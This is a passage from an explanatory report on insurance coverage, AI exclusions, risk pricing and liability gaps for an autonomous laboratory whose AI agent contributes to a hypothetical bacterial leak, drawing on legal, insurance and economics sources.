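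## What insurance covers and excludes

Companies usually buy several insurance policies, each covering a different kind of loss. An accident involving bacteria, a robot and an AI agent may not clearly fall under any of them.

### Which policy covers which harm

| Policy | What it usually pays for | Example in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Employees' treatment and part of their lost wages | A technician catches an infection |
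| General liability | Outsiders' injuries and damage to their property | Patients next door fall ill |
| Product liability | Harm caused by products the company sold | A robot's sensor misses an open tube |
| Professional or technology errors | Customers' financial losses from bad work or faulty software | A customer has to repeat a failed experiment |
| Property | The company's own buildings and equipment | A robot arm wrecks an instrument |
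| Pollution | Clean-up and claims after a harmful substance escapes | A solvent leaks into a drain |
| Cyber | Losses from hacking and data breaches | An intruder shuts down the control software |

The cyber and technology errors policies that a technology company would naturally buy often exclude bodily injury and property damage, the harms a leak causes, because their insurers expect general liability policies to cover both. An agent developer with only technology cover might have no insurance for the infected patients' claims. Other AI losses could fall under more than one policy. For example, either a cyber or a property policy may pay when an AI failure interrupts a business, according to the American law firm Jones Day (2026).

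The standard American general liability policy excludes damage to other people's belongings in the insured company's "care, custody or control". A cloud laboratory has its customers' samples in its care, so it needs separate cover for them.

### Exclusions older than AI agents

Most American general liability policies start from wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Insurers can then add or remove coverage with optional pages called endorsements.

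The basic form already excludes most injuries from pollutants that escape from the company's own premises. It defines a pollutant as any "solid, liquid, gaseous or thermal irritant or contaminant", and courts disagree about whether bacteria count. An Arizona appeal court decided in 2000 that bacteria in drinking water were not pollutants, while a Wisconsin appeal court decided in 2004 that *Listeria* in food was one. California and Illinois limit the exclusion to pollution in the everyday environmental sense, which would help a laboratory there.

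A separate endorsement on fungi and bacteria poses a greater risk to a microbiology laboratory's cover. It excludes injuries that would not have happened without exposure to bacteria "on or within a building or structure", even if something else contributed. Insurers introduced it mainly because of mould claims, but its wording also applies to escaped bacteria in a clinic. It doesn't mention viruses, so a laboratory could still be covered for a viral leak but not a bacterial one.

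Another endorsement excludes injury from the "actual or alleged transmission of a communicable disease". It was clearly meant for diseases that spread from person to person. Brucellosis, the disease that escaped from the Lanzhou factory, rarely spreads that way, so a laboratory could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to brucellosis.

Insurers can also add an endorsement that excludes injury caused by the professional services it lists. If the list included laboratory research, the exclusion could remove cover for most of what a cloud laboratory does. A professional errors policy is supposed to cover such work, but if it excludes bodily injury, neither policy would cover an infected neighbour's claim.

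The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and American courts generally interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. This helps policyholders more with the pollution exclusion than with the bacteria exclusion, whose wording is fairly clear.

### The AI exclusions of January 2026

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI accidents on the same terms as any others. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) compares this "silent AI" coverage with the situation twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

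In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, sets out what each one removes:

| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
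| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Product liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

The exclusions in CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 apply to physical harm, probably including harm from an agent's commands to a robot. ISO defines generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", and its examples include code. An agent built on a language model easily fits that definition. It is less clear whether older software that only picks the next temperature or concentration does. Big I distinguishes generative AI from ordinary AI that processes data and makes decisions, but an insurer could argue that a recommended temperature is a "response".

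The exclusion also requires an injury "arising out of" generative AI, but a loose connection may be enough. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide, warns that the exclusion may apply when AI was only one of several causes. A laboratory could lose cover because an agent wrote one protocol, even if people planned the rest of the project.

Insurers may also refuse to pay when the AI only gave advice and did not run the equipment. A white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI describes this risk for companies that use AI to investigate accidents, if the AI's advice contributes to a later injury. Haven sells software for such investigations, as Rosanes (2026) points out in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

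W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and company directors. It applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI "by any person or entity". An operator whose policy contains this exclusion could lose cover because a customer used AI, or because someone claimed that the customer had.

It isn't clear how many policies have these exclusions. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions by April, Rosanes reports. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, of 4,078 filings with state regulators by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. But a filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes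 Omnipresent* (2026) reports that nobody may know how widely insurers use the exclusions until customers renew their policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers benefit from selling cover, but his concern is reasonable for a laboratory that uses an AI agent in almost every experiment.

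### Cover written for AI

A few firms sell insurance specifically for AI. Testudo, which works through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, designed a policy for companies that use generative AI from outside suppliers. According to Big I, its coverage includes injury and property damage from "reliance on, or interaction with" AI outputs. An operator whose robots follow an AI agent's instructions seems to be relying on such outputs, so the policy could replace some of the coverage that the ISO forms remove.

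Testudo's insurance wouldn't help the agent developer in the invented case. Testudo doesn't insure companies that sell generative AI as a service or customise another company's model for a particular use, and the developer does both. Testudo says technology errors and omissions policies already cover such companies. However, those policies often exclude bodily injury.

The policy is also "claims-made", meaning it pays only for claims that arrive while it is in force. An operator sued two years after an infection would usually have no cover if it had cancelled the policy in the meantime. Big I wrote its description before Testudo began selling, so the final terms may differ.

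Munich Re, a large German insurer, and Armilla, another Lloyd's firm, also offer AI cover. But Trades Coverage found no replacement from an "admitted" insurer, meaning one licensed by a state and usually backed by a state guarantee fund that protects customers if the insurer fails. By contrast, companies could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO began excluding cyber losses.

### How public universities insure themselves

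A public university often carries much of its own risk. It sets money aside in a fund, pays ordinary claims from it and buys outside insurance for larger ones. The University of California used such a fund for its legal costs after the UCLA fire, and also owns an insurance company, Fiat Lux. Some states run a central fund for all their public bodies, and legal caps on claims against the state help limit payments.

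A university that pays claims from its own fund faces an AI exclusion only if the fund's rules include one. It could therefore pay for a leak that a commercial insurer would refuse to cover. But its outside insurer might still exclude AI, and the university would then have to pay the largest claims itself.

In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) see another weakness. If one fund covers everything, the university's financial planners may never consider how risky a particular experiment is. An outside insurer would at least have to ask about that risk before quoting a price.

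### How an insurer sets a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss (*p* × *L*, the probability times the loss, as in Learned Hand's formula) and adds a margin for expenses, profit and the chance that its estimate is wrong:

premium = *p* × *L* + margin

If the hypothetical leak had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss would be $4,000. An insurer that added a margin of half that amount would charge a premium of $6,000.

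This works well when an insurer has many similar customers. With 100,000 such laboratories, it would collect $600 million and expect about 100 leaks, costing $400 million. It could pay for 150 leaks, and bad luck alone would almost never cause that many. With only 1,000 laboratories, it would collect $6 million and expect one leak, but it would face about a one-in-four chance of two or more, which would cost at least $8 million.

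Autonomous laboratories are few, and their accidents might not be independent. If many of them used the same agent, a bad update could cause leaks in several on the same night. Lyons describes a factory where one badly calibrated AI camera approves an entire run of defective products, which leads to thousands of identical claims.

Insurers also have very little accident history to work from. In the earlier example of 30 laboratories with three accident-free years each, the true risk could still be one in 30 a year. The expected cost of the hypothetical leak would then be about $133,000 a year instead of $4,000.

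Very large losses are expensive to insure even when they are unlikely. A one-in-a-million annual chance of a $4 billion loss has an expected cost of $4,000 a year, but the insurer needs access to $4 billion in case it happens. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that much money at risk, the insurer would have to add $200 million to the annual premium. Insurers reduce this cost by using the same reserves for many unrelated risks and by buying their own insurance from reinsurers. Neither method works well for a pandemic, because it would cause claims on life, health and business policies all over the world at once.

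### Two estimates of pandemic risk

In 2014, a dispute about influenza research showed how much the assumed probability matters. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger of making flu viruses that are both deadly and easy to spread. American laboratories working with the most dangerous microbes had reported four infections at biosafety level 3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. (The total also included laboratories at other levels, so the true rate at level 3 may have been higher.)

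Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak, which gave each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, so the expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Their paper gives 2 million deaths as the low figure for a pandemic, but its assumptions produce about 17 million, which also fits the expected toll of 2,000 much better.

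Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands does this kind of research, replied in January 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, argued that the estimate ignored his laboratory's precautions. None of the reported infections had involved a virus, so he started with an infection risk below one in 70,000 per worker per year and reduced the overall risk further:

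| Fouchier's reason | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, trained staff and working in pairs | 10 times |
| Vaccination makes infection less likely | About 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure make infection less likely | 5 times |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 times |
| Quarantine limits the worker's contacts | 100 times |
| Viruses adapted to ferrets spread less well in people | 2 times |

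One estimate for a laboratory with ten workers was that an infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a comparison noting that this is more than twice the age of the universe.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the tenfold reduction arbitrary and found no data to support the hundredfold reduction for quarantine. They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker about five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also cited three recent accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent dangerous material to another laboratory, believing it was safe.

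Those accidents show the main weakness in Fouchier's calculation. He multiplies the risk reductions from each precaution, which is valid only if the precautions fail independently. Someone who carries the wrong tube out of the building bypasses the cabinets, the vaccinations and the quarantine at once. Fouchier's basic complaint is still fair, because a laboratory with better precautions should have a lower risk than average.

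The effect on price is enormous. Take a policy that would pay $10 billion after an outbreak, and leave out the insurer's margin.

| Assumptions | Annual chance | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |
| Fouchier, with three reductions changed | 6 in 10 million | $6,000 |
| Fouchier | 3 in 100 billion | 30 cents |

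The third row removes the reductions for cabinets and quarantine and uses five instead of 100 for infectiousness. Changing those three numbers multiplies the price by 20,000, and accident records are too short to show which price is right.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a later study for the US government, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, put the annual chance of an accident in this type of research in the US causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Those figures cover the whole country rather than one laboratory, and the higher is still 50 times the lower.

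### Making dangerous research carry insurance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed that grant applications for such research include the price of its risk. They argued that an experiment's benefits are much harder to estimate than its dangers, but that scientists who award grants already know how to compare uncertain benefits with a known cost. If an experiment needed $1 million for staff and equipment and had an expected accident cost of $2 million, reviewers would have to decide whether it was worth $3 million.

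Compulsory insurance is one way to price the risk of accidents in autonomous laboratories. The law would make laboratories strictly liable for these accidents and require every grant holder to buy cover. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has more reason to worry about one than a university that could never pay. The insurer would also have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately and to charge less for safer equipment.

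A public body could instead set a charge. This would remove the need to persuade insurers to take part, and the charge could cover harm that nobody can trace to one laboratory, such as a terrorist's use of published research. But Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, warn that laboratories and politicians might press the body for a convenient figure.

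The proposal concerned potential pandemic viruses, and either version could be limited to them at first. Insurance for an autonomous laboratory would be harder to price if the laboratory's agent could choose the experiments after the insurer had set the premium. The insurer would probably want to specify what the agent may do, much as a biosafety committee would.

### The nuclear model

Farquhar and colleagues found no working insurance market for these risks in 2017. They compared the situation with nuclear power before 1957, when insurers were unwilling to cover accidents that could be huge and were hard to model. The United States responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which combines compulsory insurance, a shared fund and a limit on liability.

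The owner of a commercial reactor must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release, give up most of its legal defences. Victims therefore don't have to work out whether the owner or one of its suppliers was at fault. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the federal nuclear regulator, describes where the money comes from:

1. Each site buys $500 million of private insurance, for an average premium of about $1.5 million in 2025.
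2. If the damage costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge.
3. If that isn't enough, Congress decides whether to provide more.

The first two stages could raise about $16.3 billion. The largest test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the private cover available.

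A laboratory scheme modeled on the one for nuclear reactors could be much smaller. If 1,000 laboratories each promised to pay up to $1 million after a serious release, victims would have up to $1 billion beyond the insurance of the laboratory where it happened. But nobody has a complete list of laboratories, whereas the government licenses every reactor. Owners of low-risk laboratories would also object to paying for harm from other laboratories' experiments with deadly viruses.

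Critics of the nuclear scheme see its limit on liability as a subsidy, because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Fukushima has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the scheme guarantees victims a source of money, possibly sooner than ordinary lawsuits would. Both points are sound, and a limit for laboratories would have the same drawback. But without one, insurers would probably refuse to take part, because no company could pay for a pandemic.

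The payments also aren't closely tied to safety, since after an accident a careful reactor owner contributes as much to the shared fund as a careless one. Owners don't have to set this money aside in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues worry that the whole industry carries a large uninsured risk. They suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up the money beforehand and lose it if the disaster happens.

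Premiums might also be a poor reflection of a laboratory's safety. Insurers normally charge more after an accident, but that would give laboratories a reason to hide mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest forbidding such increases, which would remove one of the few ways insurers can identify a dangerous laboratory. Insurance can also make a laboratory less careful because someone else will pay for the harm. A large excess, the part of each loss that the laboratory pays itself, would reduce that effect.

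### The invented leak and the operator's policies

Suppose the operator has workers' compensation, general liability insurance of $1 million per accident, and an extra policy that adds $5 million on the same terms. For simplicity, assume the patients sue only the operator and win their full $3 million.

| Harm | Loss | Paid if no special exclusion applies | Paid if the bacteria or AI exclusion applies |
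|---|---|---|---|
| Technician's infection | $0.6 million | $0.41 million | $0.41 million |
| Patients' illnesses | $3 million | $3 million | $0 |
| Customer's samples | $0.4 million | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $4 million | $3.41 million | $0.41 million |

The technician's workers' compensation is the most secure payment. State law sets the benefits, so the insurer can't refuse to pay them just because an agent chose the batch size. The technician would still have to sue an outside company to recover the other $190,000.

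Whether insurance pays the patients depends heavily on the policy's endorsements. With the bacteria exclusion, the insurer would have a strong case for paying nothing, and the operator would owe the $3 million itself. With only CG 40 47, the generative AI exclusion, coverage would be more open to dispute. The operator could argue that the patients fell ill because a sensor missed an open tube, especially if tests showed that a batch of the approved size would have escaped too. The insurer could reply that the agent was also sending the robot its commands, so the injuries arose from generative AI regardless of the batch's size.

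The patients' lawyers would have a reason to focus on the sensor. American liability insurers usually have to pay for a defence if any part of the lawsuit might be covered, and a claim about a faulty sensor is more likely to qualify than one about an AI agent. Focusing on the sensor might not work against the robot maker if its policy included CG 35 08, because its insurer could also point to the agent's commands, even though another company had built the agent.

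The customer would probably get nothing from these policies, because its samples were in the operator's care. The customer's own property insurance might not help much, since such policies often exclude contamination and may pay only to replace the material, not for the years of work that went into it. The operator could have bought cover for customers' samples, but it would have needed to check that the policy included contamination and valued research material above its replacement cost.

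## Whether gaps in accountability weaken the incentive to build safe agents

An uninsured agent developer with $200,000 can lose only $200,000, however much harm its agent does. It may therefore spend less on safety than it would if it had to pay for all the harm. A shortage of money is one of three gaps that can let a company avoid paying for harm.

The invented leak could fall into any of three gaps. In a no-fault gap, everybody took reasonable care and the accident happened anyway. The sensor, for example, might have failed in a way no test could have revealed. In a proof gap, somebody was careless, but the victims can't show who or can't connect the carelessness to their losses. This could happen if the model provider deleted the agent's log before anyone fell ill. In a payment gap, the victims win in court against a defendant who can't pay. The developer might owe $0.75 million and have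 only $0.2 million.

### Whether anybody is to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines upset the usual way of assigning responsibility. Normally, a manual describes what a machine will do. Operators who use the machine as described accept responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently. Both rules assume that somebody controls the machine.

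Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Systems like this learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable even if the programmers do everything right. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap in responsibility.

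An agent built on a fixed language model doesn't retrain itself, but its developer still can't predict all its choices. This raises the question of whether that unpredictability excuses the developer from responsibility for harm the agent causes.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues that new technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover it. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) argues that an engineer who deploys an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify the risks is to blame if it injures someone, even if its movements were unpredictable. A gap can therefore open only when everyone has been careful. Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to describe a case where careful people escape blame because of the machine's autonomy.

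Matthias's emphasis on control is also open to question. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and hits a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure but is still responsible because they knew the risk and chose to drive. The same reasoning would apply to an operator that lets an agent handle bacteria overnight. It would not apply to harm that nobody could have foreseen, and according to the chapter, a gap may remain in such cases.

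These replies are convincing for most laboratory accidents, including an oversized batch, which developers already have reason to expect. Even Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame but owes the parents an explanation, because every driver has a duty to guard against that kind of harm. By that standard, the people who built, tested and used an AI system may all have to answer for an accident. The practical difficulty is then dealing with so many of them. The clinic's patients may care a great deal about getting an explanation, but they would still need someone to pay for their treatment.

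Blame and incentives are also separate questions. Königs considers the fear that gaps would encourage harmful behaviour one of the two most serious worries about them, though he believes it can be answered. One possible answer, from the 2025 chapter, is that preventing a repeat doesn't require punishment, since a programmer may be able to correct the system. But somebody has to pay the programmer, and a company has less reason to do so if it bears little of the loss.

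### Blame that falls on the nearest person

When several parties share the fault, the public may blame only the one it can see. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure that they could only partly control.

In 1979, a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and operators wrongly shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators made that decision partly because they had the wrong information. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Managers had also put up with a troublesome filter for weeks instead of shutting the reactor down to fix it.

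The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how hard it is to take over from a machine in an emergency. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning resumed. Elish also cites research showing that people pay less attention and lose skills when automation does most of the work. A technician woken by an alarm from an unfamiliar experiment would have similar problems.

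Such misplaced blame isn't inevitable. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that anything was wrong. Misplaced blame is more likely when an accident makes the news at once and somebody was visibly in charge.

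Both were true of the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but failed to identify her as a pedestrian or determine that she was in its path. Uber had switched off the automatic emergency braking and was relying on its backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*), but prosecutors did not charge Uber.

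Federal investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause of the crash, and the authorities say she was streaming a television show. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers, but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence.

In the hypothetical leak, the most visible people are the technician on duty and the principal investigator. A camera might show the technician walking past the robot, while another company holds the log of the agent's decision. If everyone blames the technician's mistake, the developer is less likely to pay and has less reason to change the agent.

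### What a safeguard is worth to the developer

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how companies behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. A simple version of this analysis has a developer choose its yearly safety spending, *x*, to make the following total as small as possible:

*x* + *q* × *p*(*x*) × min(*L*, *W*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the yearly chance of harm, which falls as the developer spends more. *L* is the developer's share of the loss, *W* is its assets, and *q* is the chance that it will be held liable after an accident. If held liable, it pays min(*L*, *W*), the smaller of its share and its assets. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for keeping *q* and *W* separate, because economists had often treated escaping a claim and being unable to pay it as the same problem.

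Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $4 million harm from 2% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of $60,000 of harm a year (1.5% of $4 million), so it is worth buying. Whether the developer will buy it depends on how much of that $60,000 the developer itself would save.

| Developer's position | Its own yearly saving | Worth $50,000 to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
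| Always liable for the whole loss, and able to pay | $60,000 | Yes |
| Liable for the whole loss half the time, and able to pay | $30,000 | No |
| Always liable for 25% of the loss, and able to pay | $15,000 | No |
| Always liable, but with only $0.2 million in assets | $3,000 | No |

The safeguard is worthwhile only if *q* × min(*L*, *W*) reaches about $3.3 million. For a developer responsible for a quarter of the loss, the product is well below that, even if the developer is rich and the evidence against it is perfect. Dividing the loss fairly among the parties after an accident can therefore leave none of them with enough reason to prevent one.

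The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that bought the safeguard might not be liable for the accidents that still happened, so the safeguard would save it more money. The saving would be $80,000 for a developer that would otherwise pay the whole loss, but only $20,000 for one that would pay a quarter of it and $4,000 for one with $0.2 million in assets, so the last two still wouldn't buy the safeguard.

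The 2% chance is also 20 times the one-in-1,000 chance used for the invented leak in earlier sections. At one in 1,000, even a perfect safeguard would prevent only $4,000 of harm a year, so spending $50,000 on it would be wasteful. But a developer with $0.2 million would save up to $200 a year by preventing the leak, which could justify a few minutes spent checking the batch limit. The gaps are more likely to discourage expensive precautions, such as months of testing or a second set of sensors.

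A payment gap also weakens the incentive to limit the size of leaks. A developer with only $0.2 million would gain nothing from a safeguard that made leaks smaller but no rarer, unless it brought the loss below $0.2 million. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also considers whether a company should be doing the work at all. If an agent earned $30,000 a year and caused $80,000 of expected harm, society would be better off without it. But the same developer would expect to pay only $4,000 of that harm, so it would keep selling the agent.

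A gap that arises because no one was at fault does less to weaken the incentive to build safe agents. If a company can avoid liability by taking reasonable care, it still has a reason to take that care. But it has less reason to look for safer methods that courts don't yet expect, or to run fewer dangerous experiments.

### Restoring the incentive

A contract can pool the savings. If the developer bears 25% of the loss and three other companies bear the rest, the safeguard saves those three $45,000 a year between them. They could contribute $37,500 towards its cost. The developer would then pay $12,500 and save $15,000, and all four companies would be better off.

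The bargain fails if the companies don't expect to pay the victims. In the invented case, patients who signed no contract bear $3 million of the $4 million loss. If those patients couldn't prove their claims or collect any money, the safeguard would save the companies a combined $15,000 a year, and they would have no reason to buy it.

Insurance can close the payment gap if the premium depends on safety. An insurer covering the whole $4 million should be willing to charge about $60,000 less once the safeguard is in place. But Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't, because the company then pays the same premium however careful it is. An insurer can easily confirm that a laboratory has a second camera, but would find it much harder to judge whether a developer had tested its agent properly. Insurance also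 doesn't solve the problem of divided responsibility, since a policy covering a quarter of the loss would cost only $15,000 less.

A regulator could require the safeguard and fine companies that don't have it. Nobody would have to trace an infection, and the fine could be small enough for a poor company to pay. If inspectors had an even chance of finding the omission each year, a fine of $110,000 would cost the developer an average of $55,000, which is more than the safeguard costs. OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation is much lower than $110,000, and its rules wouldn't normally apply to an outside developer.

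### What happens when liability rises

The model predicts that companies take more care when they expect to pay for more of the harm. The evidence from other fields is mixed, and much of it does not measure safety.

Evidence from medicine offers little support for the model. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that a greater risk of lawsuits was generally not associated with better care. This doesn't refute the model, because most patients injured by negligence never sue and insurers usually pay the ones who do. Doctors therefore have a low *q*, and their premiums may barely reflect how careful they are. An agent developer with good insurance and few surviving logs would be in much the same position.

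*Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) summarises two studies in which higher product liability risk led, on average, to more research spending and more patents. This is some evidence that liability wouldn't stop companies from developing agents, but an increase in patents doesn't show that products became safer. A later study found that a sudden rise in suppliers' liability could disrupt supply chains and reduce innovation by their customers. Agent developers depend on a few model providers, so they could have the same problem if a provider decided that laboratory customers weren't worth the risk.

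The clearest evidence of fewer injuries comes from workplace inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared randomly inspected workplaces in California with similar ones that were not selected for inspection. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, and Galasso and colleagues note that the inspections had no significant effect on productivity. The result should apply fairly well to a cloud laboratory's machines and staff, since an inspector can see an unguarded robot arm. Inspecting an agent would require different skills, and its findings might not hold after the next software update.

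However, Galasso and colleagues also cite a study of mines in which safety improvements after disasters came with an 11% fall in productivity. If a safer agent is slower, its developer may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

### Laboratories after the UCLA prosecution

Galasso and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about laboratories. They followed 592 chemistry groups at the University of California from 2004 to 2017, a period that included both the fire that killed Sheri Sangji and the prosecution of Patrick Harran. They compared groups that handled chemicals with groups that did only theory or computation, which the new safety rules hardly affected.

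Safety officers said that many professors were "terrified" after the fire. At UCLA, attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012. Inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012, and some of them were unannounced. UCLA laboratories didn't reduce their use of dangerous chemicals overall, but the few heaviest users cut back, mainly on flammable substances and on hazardous ones they hadn't worked with before.

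The extra safety work seems to have had little effect on research output. Publications by the groups that handled chemicals fell by about 3% relative to the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the team's model, a professor's research effort is 1 − ρ*s*, where *s* is safety effort and ρ measures how much safety work interferes with research. Safety effort rose sharply and publications barely changed, so ρ was probably close to zero.

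These results show that laboratories changed their behaviour, but they don't show that fewer people got hurt. The effect of fear of prosecution also can't be separated from that of the new rules, because both began soon after the fire. UCLA also made safety easier, for example by paying for protective equipment. At UC Davis, training and inspections didn't increase much until after the July 2012 settlement, which imposed safety measures on every campus. This suggests that fear alone may not have been enough.

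The findings probably apply best to a principal investigator, who can change how a group works and could face prosecution personally. An agent developer's engineers, by contrast, may never meet the technician, and an accident is more likely to cost their employer money than to put one of them in court.

### Why more liability might not help

Companies already have reasons to avoid accidents. A leak can ruin equipment and drive away customers, and Uber had to stop testing in Arizona after Herzberg's death even though prosecutors never charged it. Accidents can also damage careers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science decided in 2015 to withhold recognition from Harran, whose criminal case was still open. The UCLA fire cost the university far more in legal fees and safety work than in fines.

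Adding these losses to the model makes the $50,000 safeguard worthwhile for the developer with $0.2 million if an accident would also destroy about $3.1 million of its future business. A promising start-up might have that much to lose, but a firm close to bankruptcy wouldn't. The damage to the developer's reputation also depends on customers finding out whose mistake it was. If they blame the technician or never see the logs, the developer may keep its reputation. These losses are likely to be greater for the operator, which owns the robots and has its name on the building.

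Heavy liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that tests its agent and finds dangerous behavior has created evidence that a victim's lawyer could use to prove negligence. One reader made this point in a comment on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, and proposed strict liability as the solution. A company would then gain nothing by staying ignorant, because it would have to pay either way. This argument works well for testing but less well for incident reports, since a company that is liable for every accident has a strong reason to hide the ones nobody has noticed. NIH's planned confidential scheme for reporting near misses would address that fear, but only for NIH's own penalties.

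Unclear or excessive liability can also cause too much caution. Suppose a safeguard costs $100,000 a year and prevents $60,000 of expected harm. A developer that expected courts to award three times the loss would buy it, and society would be $40,000 a year worse off. Medicine provides a real example. For many years, active-duty members of the American armed forces couldn't sue over treatment in military hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In a laboratory, excess caution might mean stopping the robots for every trivial alarm or refusing to study a disease because the insurance is too complicated.

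### Which remedy closes which gap

Strict liability for whoever deploys an agent would close the no-fault gap. The forum post proposes treating everything an AI system does as the act of the company running it, so that companies invest in safety rather than in paperwork that makes them look blameless. The proposal extends to criminal liability, which several readers opposed. One argued that a dog's owner should pay for the stitches after a bite, but that the law shouldn't treat the owner as having bitten someone on purpose. Making companies pay for harm, without criminal liability, would be enough to change the calculation in the model.

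A laboratory's operator would be the natural party to hold strictly liable because it controls the room, chooses the agent and can refuse to connect one without a batch limit. If it bore the whole $4 million, a safeguard that saved $60,000 would be worth $50,000 to it, and it could require the safeguard in its contract with the developer. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI companies are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility. That makes sense for a fault inside the model, which no laboratory could repair, but less sense for an open tube in a room the model provider has never seen.

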